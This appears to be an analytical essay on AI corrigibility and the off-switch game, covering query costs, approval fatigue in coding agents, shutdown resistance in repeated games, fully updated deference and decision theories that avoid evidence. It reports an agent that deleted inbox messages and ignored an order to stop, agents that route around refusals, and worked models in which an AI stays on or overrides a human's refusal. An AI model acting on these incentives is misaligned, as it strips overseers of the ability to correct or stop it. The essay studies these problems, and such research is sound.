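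If the decision concerned a house and every value of U were a thousand times larger, asking would be worth up to 500 to the AI in the second case if the user were perfect, and up to 90 if the user erred 1 percent of the time. The cost of asking would probably rise by much less than a factor of a thousand. So that cost mostly discourages questions about small matters, whereas the damage from a fixed error rate grows in proportion to the stakes.

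Suppose clearing a mug is worth 1 with probability 0.99 and −5 with probability 0.01, because the user occasionally wants it left where it is. The expected gain is then G = 0.99 and the expected loss is L = 0.05. If each question reduces the value by 0.2 and there are 200 such actions in a day, an assistant that always asks produces a total value of 200 × (0.99 − 0.2) = 158. One that never asks produces 200 × (0.99 − 0.05) = 188. The user is better off with the second assistant, even though about twice a day it clears a mug she wanted left alone.

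### Not asking and not obeying

An AI can fail to defer in two different ways. It can clear the mug without asking, or it can ask, hear "no" and clear the mug anyway. The off-switch game does not distinguish between these, because in that model the human can no longer intervene once the AI acts without asking.

A query cost alone can give the AI a reason to skip the question, but not to ignore the answer. Once the human has answered, ignoring her would not recover the cost. If she says "stop" without being asked, the AI gets her answer without any query cost. If she never errs, her order shows that U, the value of going ahead, is negative, so the AI does better by switching off, which is worth 0. In the second hotel case, a refusal means that the booking is worth −5 on average.

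The same separation holds when the human sometimes errs. For an AI that leans towards acting, obeying her refusals saves (1 − ε)L on average and forfeits εG. The AI has reason to obey if the difference, L − ε(G + L), is above zero, and reason to ask if it is above c. When the difference lies between zero and c, the AI acts without asking but stops if told to. The second hotel case falls in this band when ε is 1 percent and c is 0.1. Above the break-even error rate of about 1.2 percent, the AI would rather not obey even if c were zero, because its reason to disobey comes from what it believes about her errors.

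An AI that acts without asking but stops on command still leaves the user a working off switch, as long as she notices the problem in time. Real failures can combine acting without asking with ignoring an order to stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. The drawbacks of asking could explain why the agent did not confirm first, although nothing in the account suggests that it weighed them. Its refusal to stop would need a different explanation, since she had already given the order.

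*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, describes a milder problem. After a person denies a request, agents by design look for another way to get the same result. This is useful if she objected only to the method, but if she objected to the result, the agent may still do what she wanted to prevent while respecting the wording of her refusal. The off-switch game cannot represent this behaviour, because a refusal ends the game.

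### What a skipped question gives up

Suppose the human never errs and the AI's beliefs are accurate. An answer is then worth min(G, L), before subtracting the cost c of asking. The AI strictly prefers not to ask only when min(G, L) is less than c, so each question it skips because of the cost loses less than c in expected value and saves c. On average, the human therefore gains when the AI doesn't ask. By not asking, the household assistant gives up 0.05 per mug, or 10 a day, and saves the user 40 a day in interruptions.

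If the human sometimes errs, the bound still holds, but only for questions that the AI would have asked if asking had no cost, because the value of the answer to such a question lies between zero and c.

This result is reassuring, but it is weaker than it seems. The bound applies to each question separately, so over n skipped questions the limit is n times c, and an agent that takes thousands of actions a day can lose a great deal in small amounts. Asking about several actions at once helps somewhat. "Shall I clear the living room?" is about as much trouble as a question about one mug, and the answer would reveal that the guests are coming back, but not that one of the mugs has paintbrushes soaking in it. The bound also leaves out anything an answer would have taught the AI about later decisions, which matters when there is more than one round.

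The bound also depends on the AI's estimate of L, so a low query cost does not guarantee a low loss if that estimate is wrong. Suppose a question costs 1 and the AI believes the range is −10 to 90. It does not ask, because it expects to lose only 0.5 by not asking. If the range is really −40 to 60, the expected loss is 8.

Rare catastrophes are the most worrying case. L is an average, so a one-in-ten-million chance of losing a million units raises it by only 0.1. If asking a question loses 0.2 units and there is no other risk, the AI acts without asking. Across ten million independent actions of this kind, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent.

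The AI is right by its own standard, since asking ten million questions would cost two million units and prevent an expected loss of one million. Anyone who thinks that no saving of attention can justify some losses is objecting to the payoffs, and the AI could in principle have different ones. A harder problem is that it is hardly possible to tell from experience whether a risk is one in ten million or one in a million. At the higher risk, L would be 1, five times the cost of asking.

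### What approval costs in practice

The best evidence on how much an AI's questions burden users comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent required approval by default for every file write and shell command, so users could not start a large task and walk away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports hundreds of approval prompts per session.

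In Yan's experiment, 34 people from outside the software industry allowed or denied each of 18 actions in a simulated day with an AI assistant. They took 142 seconds on average, or only about 8 seconds per action. If a person's time is worth 60 dollars an hour, 8 seconds costs about 13 cents. That is more than the 10-cent expected loss from a one-in-ten-thousand chance of doing 1,000 dollars' worth of damage. At the same pace, 300 prompts would take about 40 minutes.

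The answers were not very reliable. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants approved these 40 percent of the time. They also refused actions that the task required about 6 percent of the time. The 40 percent figure probably overstates their mistakes, because the unrequested action they approved most often was a phone call to confirm a flight, which many of them may have welcomed. Without that call, the figure is 32 percent.

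Careful review takes much longer. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues spent about 80 times as long on each silent defect they resolved as Yan's participants spent on an approval. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the gap suggests that c and ε depend on each other, though the formula treats them as independent. A human can lower her error rate by spending more time on each answer, which raises the cost of asking her.

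### Approval becomes a habit

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so this figure alone does not show that people have stopped reading. In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

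Anthropic published these results to support a product that replaces most of the prompts, and the testers had no files of their own to protect. People may well be more careful with their own work. Still, the decline over a session suggests that each question takes time and also makes the answers to later questions less reliable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

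The decline raises the expected loss needed to justify a question. Suppose the human never refuses a good action but approves a share a of the bad ones, and the AI leans towards acting. The incentive to defer is then (1 − a)L − c, so a question is worth asking only if the expected loss L exceeds c/(1 − a), where c is the query cost. If the human catches 17 percent of bad actions, L must exceed about six times the query cost. If the human catches 5 percent, it must exceed 20 times.

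Skipping the question still gives up less than c, but only because the user would have caught so little. The expected loss from the action itself can be almost 20 times c. If the user approves everything, any c above zero makes the AI stop asking.

Fewer prompts do not necessarily lead to better answers. Another group in Yan's study first chose a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could allow the action, require the AI to ask first, or never allow it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The comparison with the first group is loose, because participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw.

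What the AI asks about may matter more than how often it asks. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan may contain more to disagree with, but it also lets the human see what a series of harmless-looking steps would lead to.

### When the human turns the questions off

In the model, the AI decides whether a question is worth asking. With coding agents, the human often makes that decision herself. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, and that 62 percent of users have at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users run about 20 percent of sessions with full automatic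 approval, and the share rises with experience.

This may be reasonable for a user who knows the agent well, but she can misjudge L as easily as the AI can. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 incident reports, 80 of which involved automatic approval. People don't report the sessions in which it caused no trouble, so the figure is weak evidence of how risky automatic approval is.

Knowing the risks does not seem to be enough to make people check more. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70 percent among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43 percent among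 developers who did not. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more freely, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

In the survey, 83 percent of respondents said that agents reduced their workload, but 63 percent found at least half of the ten listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. More than two thirds agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. These are self-reports from a sample that was not meant to be representative.

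Developers have tried to reduce the number of questions without giving up protection. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that prompts fell by 84 percent when the agent could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. In the model's terms, the sandbox lowers L enough that most questions are no longer worth asking. This works only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

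Anthropic's auto mode, which became the default for several subscription plans in August 2026, sends each action to an automated classifier instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the paid testers. Checking with a classifier takes very little time or effort, but the agent is then deferring to another program, which has to estimate what the user wants much as the agent does. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

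### A safety case that relied on human oversight

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals, partly because getting past the company's oversight would take the stealth of a highly skilled human. This step relied on the premise that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm.

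Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found that the premise rested on an intuitive analogy with employees. The safety case did not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene, or how they would shut it down. Barrett and colleagues also argued that review capacity was unlikely to grow with the volume of AI output, that commercial pressure favoured weaker checks, and that reviewers would face time pressure and alert fatigue. DeepMind had acknowledged some of these weaknesses.

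One counterexample shows why a willingness to obey may not be enough. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The software had no objective of its own and no reason to resist a shutdown, but it did this damage before ordinary controls stopped it.

Barrett and colleagues established that DeepMind's safety case depended on a level of human attention that nobody had measured. Gaube and colleagues likewise count available time and resources among the conditions for effective oversight, and warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The review by Barrett and colleagues does not show that DeepMind's oversight would fail, and they could not tell whether the company had used the safety case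 to decide on deployment or had published it only as research.

A limit on the reviewer's time also changes what c means. A reviewer with four hours a day and five minutes per review can check 48 actions. That is almost half of the AI's actions if it takes 100 a day, but fewer than one in 200 if it takes 10,000. The cost of asking her about one action then includes the value of the check she gives up on another, so c rises as the AI takes more actions, even if each review takes no longer.

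## More than one round

The off-switch game ends after one proposal and one answer, so an AI that switches itself off gives up only the action it proposed. If an assistant that works for someone for months shuts down today, it also gives up whatever it could have done for that person later. Each answer it hears also changes what it believes when the next proposal comes up. Both effects weaken deference.

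### The value of staying on

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds. The AI has two possible actions, a and b. Taking action a is worth −1 each time and taking action b is worth +1, but only the human knows this. In each round the AI can act, propose an action, skip the round, or switch itself off for good. The human never errs, but she can give only two answers, "go ahead" and "shut down". Unlike in the original game, the AI chooses what to do after hearing her answer.

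Suppose the AI proposes a in the first round and the human orders it to shut down. The AI correctly infers that a is worth zero or less. In a one-round game, it would then have nothing to gain by staying on. Here, 99 rounds remain, and her order was only about a. If the AI skips the rest of the first round, proposes b in the second and gets approval, it can take b 99 times and gain 99 units that it would have forgone by obeying.

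The AI expects to gain by staying on even when it is unsure that b is good. If it gives b a probability q of being worth +1, staying on is worth 99q, because the human will refuse b if it is bad and the AI can then switch off at no loss. Even when q is 1 percent, staying on is worth 0.99 and obeying is worth 0. Freedman and Gleave conclude that an AI of this kind will generally not shut down on command as long as it has another action to propose.

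*Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley that describes the same incentive in general terms. Under certain assumptions, an AI will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press to the outcome it expects with one. One assumption is that the AI cares only about the consequences of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

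Cullen and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by training simple game-playing agents to be neutral about how long they run. Such an agent picks at random between a short run and a long one, and does as well as it can in whichever it gets. David Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a longer run is often worth having. In the 100-round game, an AI that chose with equal odds between stopping now and carrying on would lose an average of 49.5 of the 99 units, even if the human wanted it to continue.

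### A third answer

Freedman and Gleave propose a smaller change. They give the human a third answer, "wait", which tells the AI not to take the proposed action but lets it stay on. If she dislikes action a but knows that b is worth taking, she says "wait", and the AI proposes b in the next round. If she orders a shutdown when she could have said "wait", the AI can infer that b is no good either, so it has no reason to stay on.

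| Rounds | Answers available | What the AI does when the human orders shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go ahead, shut down | obeys |
| 1 | go ahead, wait, shut down | obeys |
| 100 | go ahead, shut down | stays on and proposes b |
| 100 | go ahead, wait, shut down | obeys |

The failure therefore requires both repetition and a two-answer channel. Repetition gives the AI something to lose by shutting down. With only two answers, the human has to use "shut down" both to reject the current action and to reject everything the AI could do, so the AI can't tell which one the human means.

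An obedient AI would not have solved the problem with two answers, because the human would have had a reason to approve an action she knows to be harmful. Refusing a would end the game with a total of 0. She would lose 1 by approving a, but gain 99 in the remaining rounds if the AI then moved on to b. The AI might conclude from her approval that she likes a. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* avoids this confusion in another way. In its shutdown game, the human sends her wish for a shutdown as a separate part of her message. Her preferences about tasks and her preferences about shutdown should not depend on each other.

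The repair assumes that the human never errs. Suppose the AI initially thinks b is equally likely to be good or bad, and the human answers wrongly one time in a hundred, independently each time. After she orders it to shut down, the AI still thinks b has a 1 percent chance of being good. It can stay on, ask about b in the next two rounds, and take b only if she approves both times. This plan is worth about 0.95, so the AI ignores the order. In this example, deducting one unit from the payoff for each question would be enough to make it obey.

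### Orders the AI cannot explain

A human may want to shut an AI down for reasons that have nothing to do with its proposals. She may have noticed a fault in its hardware, or learned that someone has hacked it. The AI can obey without knowing the reason, as long as it treats the order as a sign that she has one and thinks that reason could be important enough to justify shutting down.

Suppose the AI knows from other evidence that b is worth +1, so the order cannot mean that nothing is worth doing. Either the human has made a mistake, which happens 1 percent of the time, or she has a reason the AI cannot see. The AI gave such reasons a prior probability of 0.1 percent. After the order, it puts the chance of a hidden reason at about 9 percent and of a mistake at about 91 percent. Staying on is worth 99 if she made a mistake, so the AI obeys only if it thinks that staying on would do at least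 990 units of harm when there is a hidden reason. With one round left, 10 units would be enough. An AI that gives hidden reasons no probability never obeys here, however serious her reason is.

Thorstad argues, on the optimistic side, that Thornley's theorem describes what an AI prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, and that a request changes its beliefs. He takes a person's intervention as a credible sign that something terrible may happen if the AI continues, and argues that many AIs would then want to shut down because the harm would be so great. In the example, this means that the possible loss is far above 990. That is plausible for an AI that takes catastrophes seriously and allows for reasons it cannot see. But the threshold rises with the number of rounds left, so the same order is less likely to persuade an AI that expects a long and useful future.

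The human's side of the calculation can change too. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) treats a repeated problem as a series of one-step problems, one for each moment at which the AI could shut down, with its earlier actions as part of the background. The paper notes that an AI can use those earlier actions to make itself indispensable. If switching off the household assistant would now leave the user 50 units worse off, because it alone knows the family's medication schedule, she does better to allow an action worth −10. The switch is then nearly useless, even though she is judging correctly and the AI is obeying her.

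Carey and Everitt therefore add a condition they call caution, which requires that shutting the AI down would not, on average, leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline. They prove that a cautious AI is beneficial on average if it also always obeys and makes sure the human asks for a shutdown whenever she needs one. The theorem describes how a safe AI would behave, but not what would give an AI the incentive to behave that way.

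### Long plans and small steps

Any repeated game can be rewritten as one decision about a plan that specifies what the AI will do in each round for every answer it might get. Freedman and Gleave use this to reduce the 100-round game to the form of the original, with the human judging whole plans. But long plans are harder to judge than single actions, so Freedman and Gleave expect the human's error rate to rise with the number of rounds, and the AI to become more willing to disregard her.

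A simple model gives an idea of how quickly this could happen. Suppose the human misreads each step of a plan 1 percent of the time, and one misread step is enough to make her answer wrong. Her error rate is then 2 percent for a plan of two steps and 9.6 percent for one of ten. If the AI's beliefs about the value of the whole plan match the hotel ranges used earlier, these are the longest plans it would let her judge:

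| Range of U for the plan | Break-even error rate | Longest plan on which the AI defers |
|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 31% | 36 steps |
| −25 to 75 | 10% | 10 steps |
| −10 to 90 | 1.2% | 1 step |

Freedman and Gleave suggest that the human should approve only plans in which the AI asks about a single action at each step. She can check that a plan has this form without working out its consequences, and then judge each action when it comes up. The drawback is that longer plans require her to answer more questions.

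A more serious objection, from a commenter on their article, is that small steps are not necessarily easy to judge. If an AI asked a human to approve each bit it sent over an internet connection, she would understand every question but have no idea what she was allowing. One of the authors agrees that there is no obvious right scale. "Make paperclips" could be one action, but so could building a paperclip factory or bending one piece of wire. How to choose between such scales remains an open problem.

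### How learning uses up doubt

In the cases so far, the AI disobeyed because it had other things to do. Playing repeated rounds can also make it insist on the very action the human refuses.

Take a single action that the AI can repeat in every round. It is worth either +10 or −10 each time, with equal probability, and the human's answer is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently in each round. If p is the AI's probability that the action is bad, then G = 10(1 − p) and L = 10p. While the AI leans towards acting, the formula for errors at a fixed rate gives

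Δ = L − ε(G + L) = 10p − 10ε = 10(p − ε)

So the AI has a positive incentive to defer only while the probability of "bad" exceeds the human's error rate.

At the start, p is 50 percent. A bad action gets approved 10 percent of the time and a good one 90 percent. Each approval therefore cuts the odds that the action is bad to a ninth, and each refusal multiplies them by nine.

| Approvals so far | Probability of "bad" | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Probability of "bad" if the next answer is a refusal |
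|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 4 | 90% |
| 1 | 10% | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 9.76 | 8.88 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 9.97 | 8.99 | 1.2% |

After one approval, the AI is indifferent between deferring and acting. After two approvals, it would override a refusal, because even a refusal would leave it 90 percent sure that the action is good.

A more reliable human would not make the deference last longer. With equal starting odds, one approval brings p, the probability of "bad", down to her error rate ε, for any ε above zero and below 50 percent. If she errs 1 percent of the time, p falls to 1 percent and the AI is again indifferent. Her reliability makes the AI trust her answers more, but it also makes the AI learn faster from the answers it already has. If she never errs, one approval settles the question, and from then on the AI is indifferent because it knows what she will say.

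The calculation assumes that her errors are independent. If she approved the action because of a blind spot, she will keep approving it, and the AI learns nothing from her second approval. The probability of "bad" then stays at 10 percent, while an AI that assumes independence calculates 1.2 percent. This is an example of learning from a wrong model, which a later section covers.

### Fully updated deference

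Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference* describes this as an obstacle to basing corrigibility on an AI's uncertainty about its goals. The hope was that the AI would let people shut it down because they know something about its true goal that it does not. Yudkowsky objects that the AI would do better to learn what they know by observing them than to shut down, and that once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.

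Suppose two theories of what people want remain equally likely. The best outcome under each theory is worth 100 if the theory is true and 0 if it is false. An AI that guesses which theory is true can expect 50. If people know which theory is true and would achieve 60 without the AI, the AI does better to shut down and leave the task to them. But if it can refuse to shut down, find out which theory is true and then act on it, it can expect 100.

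If the AI can foresee that it will know enough later, it has a reason to avoid being shut down even before it finishes learning, so learning adds to the long-run value of staying on. The AI that ignored an order so that it could ask about b twice more was acting on the same incentive.

Yudkowsky considers several ways to keep the AI uncertain and finds that each defeats its own purpose. If the AI believes that it cannot learn the true goal from what people do, it has no reason to think that their decisions will serve that goal. If people's behaviour fits several theories of the goal and does fairly well under all of them, the AI can probably find something that does even better under all of them. If nothing could ever resolve the AI's uncertainty, it averages over the theories and behaves as though it had one fixed goal. He suggests that people would like an AI that believes its own way of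 learning may have flaws that more learning will not correct, but he knows of no accepted way to build one.

### Does a well-informed AI need correcting?

One reply is that an AI that has learned correctly no longer needs an off switch. This is right on average in the two-approval example, where the AI can expect to produce 956 units over the remaining 98 rounds by acting and 870 by deferring every time. A human who understood the calculation and trusted its inputs would tell the AI to stop deferring to her.

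Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley research centre CHAI, defended a version of this reply in an exchange with Yudkowsky, reported in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that an AI ends up certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave the true goal zero probability. If the AI's final goal differed so slightly from the true one that people got 99.9 percent of the possible value, they would probably still do far better than on their own. He also questioned whether the AI could refuse shutdown in order to learn, because continuing to observe is itself an action, and an uncertain AI has a reason to ask before doing it unless it is guaranteed to be harmless.

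Yudkowsky answered that the AI stops learning when it no longer expects to find evidence worth the effort, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can predict when this will happen. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to write would leave the AI's average estimate far from what people value. If someone did find a perfect rule, nobody would need to stop the AI, but it would still not let anyone shut it down or change the rule.

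Russell's figure of 99.9 percent does not settle the matter, because it measures the error by how much value people lose. Much of the disagreement between the two is about whether a small mistake in the AI's description of human values leads to a small loss. Both accept that an AI with a correct prior and a correct way of learning ends up serving people well, and the article's author concludes that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. The off switch matters most in that case, so the reply does not show that an AI will defer when it is wrong.

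Thorstad's point that an order to stop is itself evidence applies here too. In the two-approval example, a refusal after both approvals raises the AI's probability of "bad" from 1.2 to 10 percent. The AI treats the order as evidence, but that evidence is not strong enough to make it stop.

Raising the stakes keeps the AI obedient for only a little longer. Suppose the loss from a bad outcome is 1,000 instead of 10, and the AI keeps asking before it acts. It would still obey a refusal after three approvals, but not after four. Making the loss a hundred times larger adds only two rounds, because each approval cuts the odds of a bad outcome by a factor of nine. Thorstad does suggest letting people express how strong their concerns are. An order that people hardly ever give by mistake would count for much more than an ordinary refusal, but only as long as they rarely use it.

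### Deference as a separate reward

If learning weakens the incentive to defer, a designer could base the incentive on something else. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this for an off-switch game with many rounds, in which risky actions gradually erode human control and the AI can also create other AIs. He first proves that no single reward can make an AI corrigible in every environment of a certain kind. Part of the reason, as in the 100-round game, is that the AI resists shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than the 0 it gets for being off.

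Nayebi's alternative has five separate rewards with decreasing weights. The reward with the most weight is +1 when the AI proposes an action and waits, and −1 when it acts at once or switches itself off. The reward for usefulness has the least weight. The AI defers because it is rewarded for deferring, whatever it believes about U, so the number of approvals it has received makes no difference. He proves a limit on the probability that the AI will act without approval, lie or do something irreversible, even if it has learned the rewards imperfectly.

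The theorem for many rounds holds only if later rounds count for much less than the present one. Each round counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is the discount factor. Three safety margins, built from the weights, must each exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest reward that one round can bring. They must be this large to outweigh any effect the AI's present choice could have on its later rewards, including those for deferring. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, which is less than a quarter of the largest reward. So 2γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/4, which means γ must be below 1/9.

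With a discount factor that low, all later rounds together count for less than an eighth of the present one. The guarantee therefore covers an AI that barely cares about the future and so has little to gain from staying on. A tighter proof might cover more patient AIs, but the current theorem does not apply to the 100-round game, where every round counts equally.

An AI can also prevent a shutdown order from being given. In one of the games in Carey (2017), *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, the AI is built to obey every shutdown instruction, but its reward is faulty, and it chooses a path on which the human never gets to use the button. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also extends the off-switch game to many states. A later section covers that paper and the other assumptions it drops.

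### Does deference fail gracefully?

Freedman and Gleave find the way their AIs disobey somewhat reassuring. An AI that does not shut down on command typically pauses, waits for more information or does something cautious, and is unlikely to carry out the proposal the human has just refused. They suggest that corrigibility may therefore fail gracefully, and that researchers should treat it as a matter of degree.

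The 100-round game supports them. The AI stays on, but it drops action a and asks about action b before doing anything else. The human can veto every harmful action, and her only loss is that the AI is still running. The AI fails gracefully here as long as staying on does no harm. If she ordered the shutdown because an intruder had taken control of the AI, staying on is itself harmful, and a cautious next proposal does not help her.

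The claim fails outright when learning has left the AI with too little doubt. After two approvals, the AI takes the action even when the human refuses it, and in one such case out of ten she is right to refuse. The harm depends on whether the AI keeps listening. Suppose the action is bad and she approved it twice by mistake. An AI that hears her answer in every round, and acts as long as approvals outnumber refusals, takes the bad action 1.5 more times on average before refusals equal approvals. An AI that stops listening takes it in all 98 remaining rounds and loses 980 units. If asking carried no penalty and the AI's model were correct, it would keep listening, but a large enough penalty for asking would make it stop.

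A commenter doubted that assistance games produce nearly corrigible AIs at all, arguing that these games let people correct what the AI believes about its goal but not how it forms those beliefs. A co-author replied that "nearly corrigible" described only some of the behaviours in their examples, such as skipping rounds until more information arrives, and that they did not claim an optimal AI would always or even often behave like that.

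## An AI that does not value or trust its own learning

How an AI forms its beliefs also affects whether it wants the human's answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the AI's incentive to defer with the value of free information, which suggests that any sensible AI would want to hear from the human before it acts. Neth objects that the value of free information depends on how the AI makes decisions and on whether it is certain that it will learn correctly. An AI may also want to hear the answer without intending to obey it.

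### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. An agent that can learn something before it chooses should therefore expect to do at least as well as if it chose at once, though what it learns may turn out to be misleading.

Let f be the option that looks best now. The agent's present estimate of f is the average of the estimates it would have after each possible piece of evidence e, weighted by the probability of e. After learning e, it can still choose f, and it will switch only to an option that then looks better. Whatever it learns, it expects at least as much from its new choice as from f. Averaging over the evidence gives

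Σ p(e) max E[option | e] ≥ max E[option]

where each maximum is over the available options. Learning is strictly better unless one option would be best whatever the evidence.

Neth illustrates this in *Rational Aversion to Information* with a race between two horses that are equally likely to win. A bet wins 1 if the chosen horse comes first and loses 2 if it doesn't, so either bet is worth −0.5 and it is better not to bet. One horse has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain, and the other has a 3/4 chance in sunshine. Rain and sunshine are equally likely, and an accurate forecast is free. A bettor who hears the forecast first can back the favoured horse, which raises the expected payoff from 0 to 3/4 − 2/4 = 0.25.

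The proof requires the agent to maximize expected utility, both now and after it learns. The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalize, because otherwise its present estimate of f need not equal the average of its later estimates. The evidence must be free, and the same options must remain available afterwards. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) also lists the condition that the agent's actions do not change the probabilities of the possible states of the world.

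The agent's utility function must stay the same too. Neth notes that a proposal might change what the user wants, and that an AI might have an incentive to steer her towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. He sets this aside, but it would remain a problem even if the AI let people switch it off.

### Hearing "no" and going ahead

Deferring violates the premise about options. An AI that only listens can still book the hotel after hearing "no", but an AI that defers cannot. Good's theorem therefore guarantees that listening is never worse than deciding at once, but doesn't guarantee the same for deferring.

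Suppose the confident hotel AI, with a range of −10 to 90, has a user who answers wrongly 2 percent of the time. Booking at once is worth 40, and deferring is worth 40.5 − 0.02 × 41, or about 39.7. The AI would therefore rather book, because the user's error rate is above the break-even rate of 1.2 percent. Listening is also worth exactly 40, because the AI would book whatever the user said.

This AI satisfies every premise of Good's theorem. It doesn't object to hearing the user's answer, but the answer doesn't change what it does. Neth calls this kind of incentive to listen "cold comfort".

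The difference would also be hard to see from outside. The user approves the hotel about 88 percent of the time, and when she does, an AI that merely listens acts exactly as a deferring AI would. She can tell which one she has only when she refuses. A long record of an AI asking for permission and then acting on approvals is therefore weak evidence that it would stop if told to.

### Extra weight on bad outcomes

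Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory describes agents that care about more than a gamble's average utility. Such an agent values a gamble by starting with the utility of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. For an expected-utility maximizer, the function is the probability itself. A cautious agent might square the probability, so that a 50 percent chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25 percent.

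Suppose an action is worth +10 or −10 with equal probability, and the human answers wrongly 20 percent of the time. Asking the human leads to +10 in 40 percent of cases, 0 in 50 percent and −10 in 10 percent. An expected-utility maximizer values asking at 3, so it asks. The cautious AI starts from −10, adds 10 × 0.9² for the chance of getting at least 0, and adds 10 × 0.4² for the chance of getting +10. The total is −10 + 8.1 + 1.6 = −0.3, which is less than the 0 it gets by switching itself off, so it prefers to switch itself off without asking.

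Letting the AI ignore the answer would not change its decision. After a "yes", the action would be 80 percent likely to be good, and the AI would value it at −10 + 20 × 0.8² = 2.8 and go ahead. After a "no", it would switch off. The AI can foresee that it would follow the answer either way, so it faces the same gamble that it now values at −0.3. It therefore declines an answer that is free and usually right. According to Neth, agents of this kind avoid information because they give special weight to the risk of misleading evidence, which here is the 10 percent chance that a mistaken approval leads to harm.

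With this weighting, the aversion mostly leads to safe behavior. The undecided AI stops asking once the error rate exceeds about 18 percent, compared with 50 percent for an expected-utility maximizer, but it then switches itself off. If the action is 90 percent likely to be good, an expected-utility maximizer acts without asking once the error rate exceeds 10 percent. The cautious AI does so above about 11 percent, so caution makes it slightly more willing to ask when the alternative is to act.

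Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent is rational. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, argue that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable as a way of forming beliefs. Others object to any theory that allows an agent to refuse free evidence, and Neth reports that Buchak herself considers this a serious drawback.

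### Probabilities that are not exact

An AI without enough information to give every possibility a precise probability can use a set of probability distributions instead and, for example, judge each option by its worst expected value across the set. Learning can make such an AI less certain, an effect called dilation.

Suppose an AI is 70 percent sure that an action is worth +10, and that it is otherwise worth −10. The AI has no idea how to read the human's gestures, so her apparent answer could be right anywhere from 10 to 90 percent of the time. After an apparent "yes" or an apparent "no", the probability that the action is good could be anything from 21 to 95 percent. If the AI judges by the worst case, acting is then worth about −5.9, so it would switch off after either answer. Acting without looking at her is worth 4, so it prefers not to look.

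*When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) examines such cases and shows that ignoring the information can lead to the decision with the best worst case. The result here is more worrying than in the risk-weighted example, because the AI avoids the human's answer in order to act. *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) favours decision theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over those that require it to. An AI that followed a permissive theory might still listen to the human, but a designer couldn't count on it.

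Neither of these decision rules gives the AI a reason to refuse a human who never errs. Deferring to her yields the larger of U and 0, so neither acting nor switching off can do better, whatever U is. This argument requires only that the AI's rule never rank an option above one that does at least as well in every case. Both rules meet this condition, which is weaker than maximizing expected utility. Neth's objection therefore has less force against the original game than it first appears to. The objection matters once the human can be wrong, because the AI's decision rule then affects how much human error it will tolerate.

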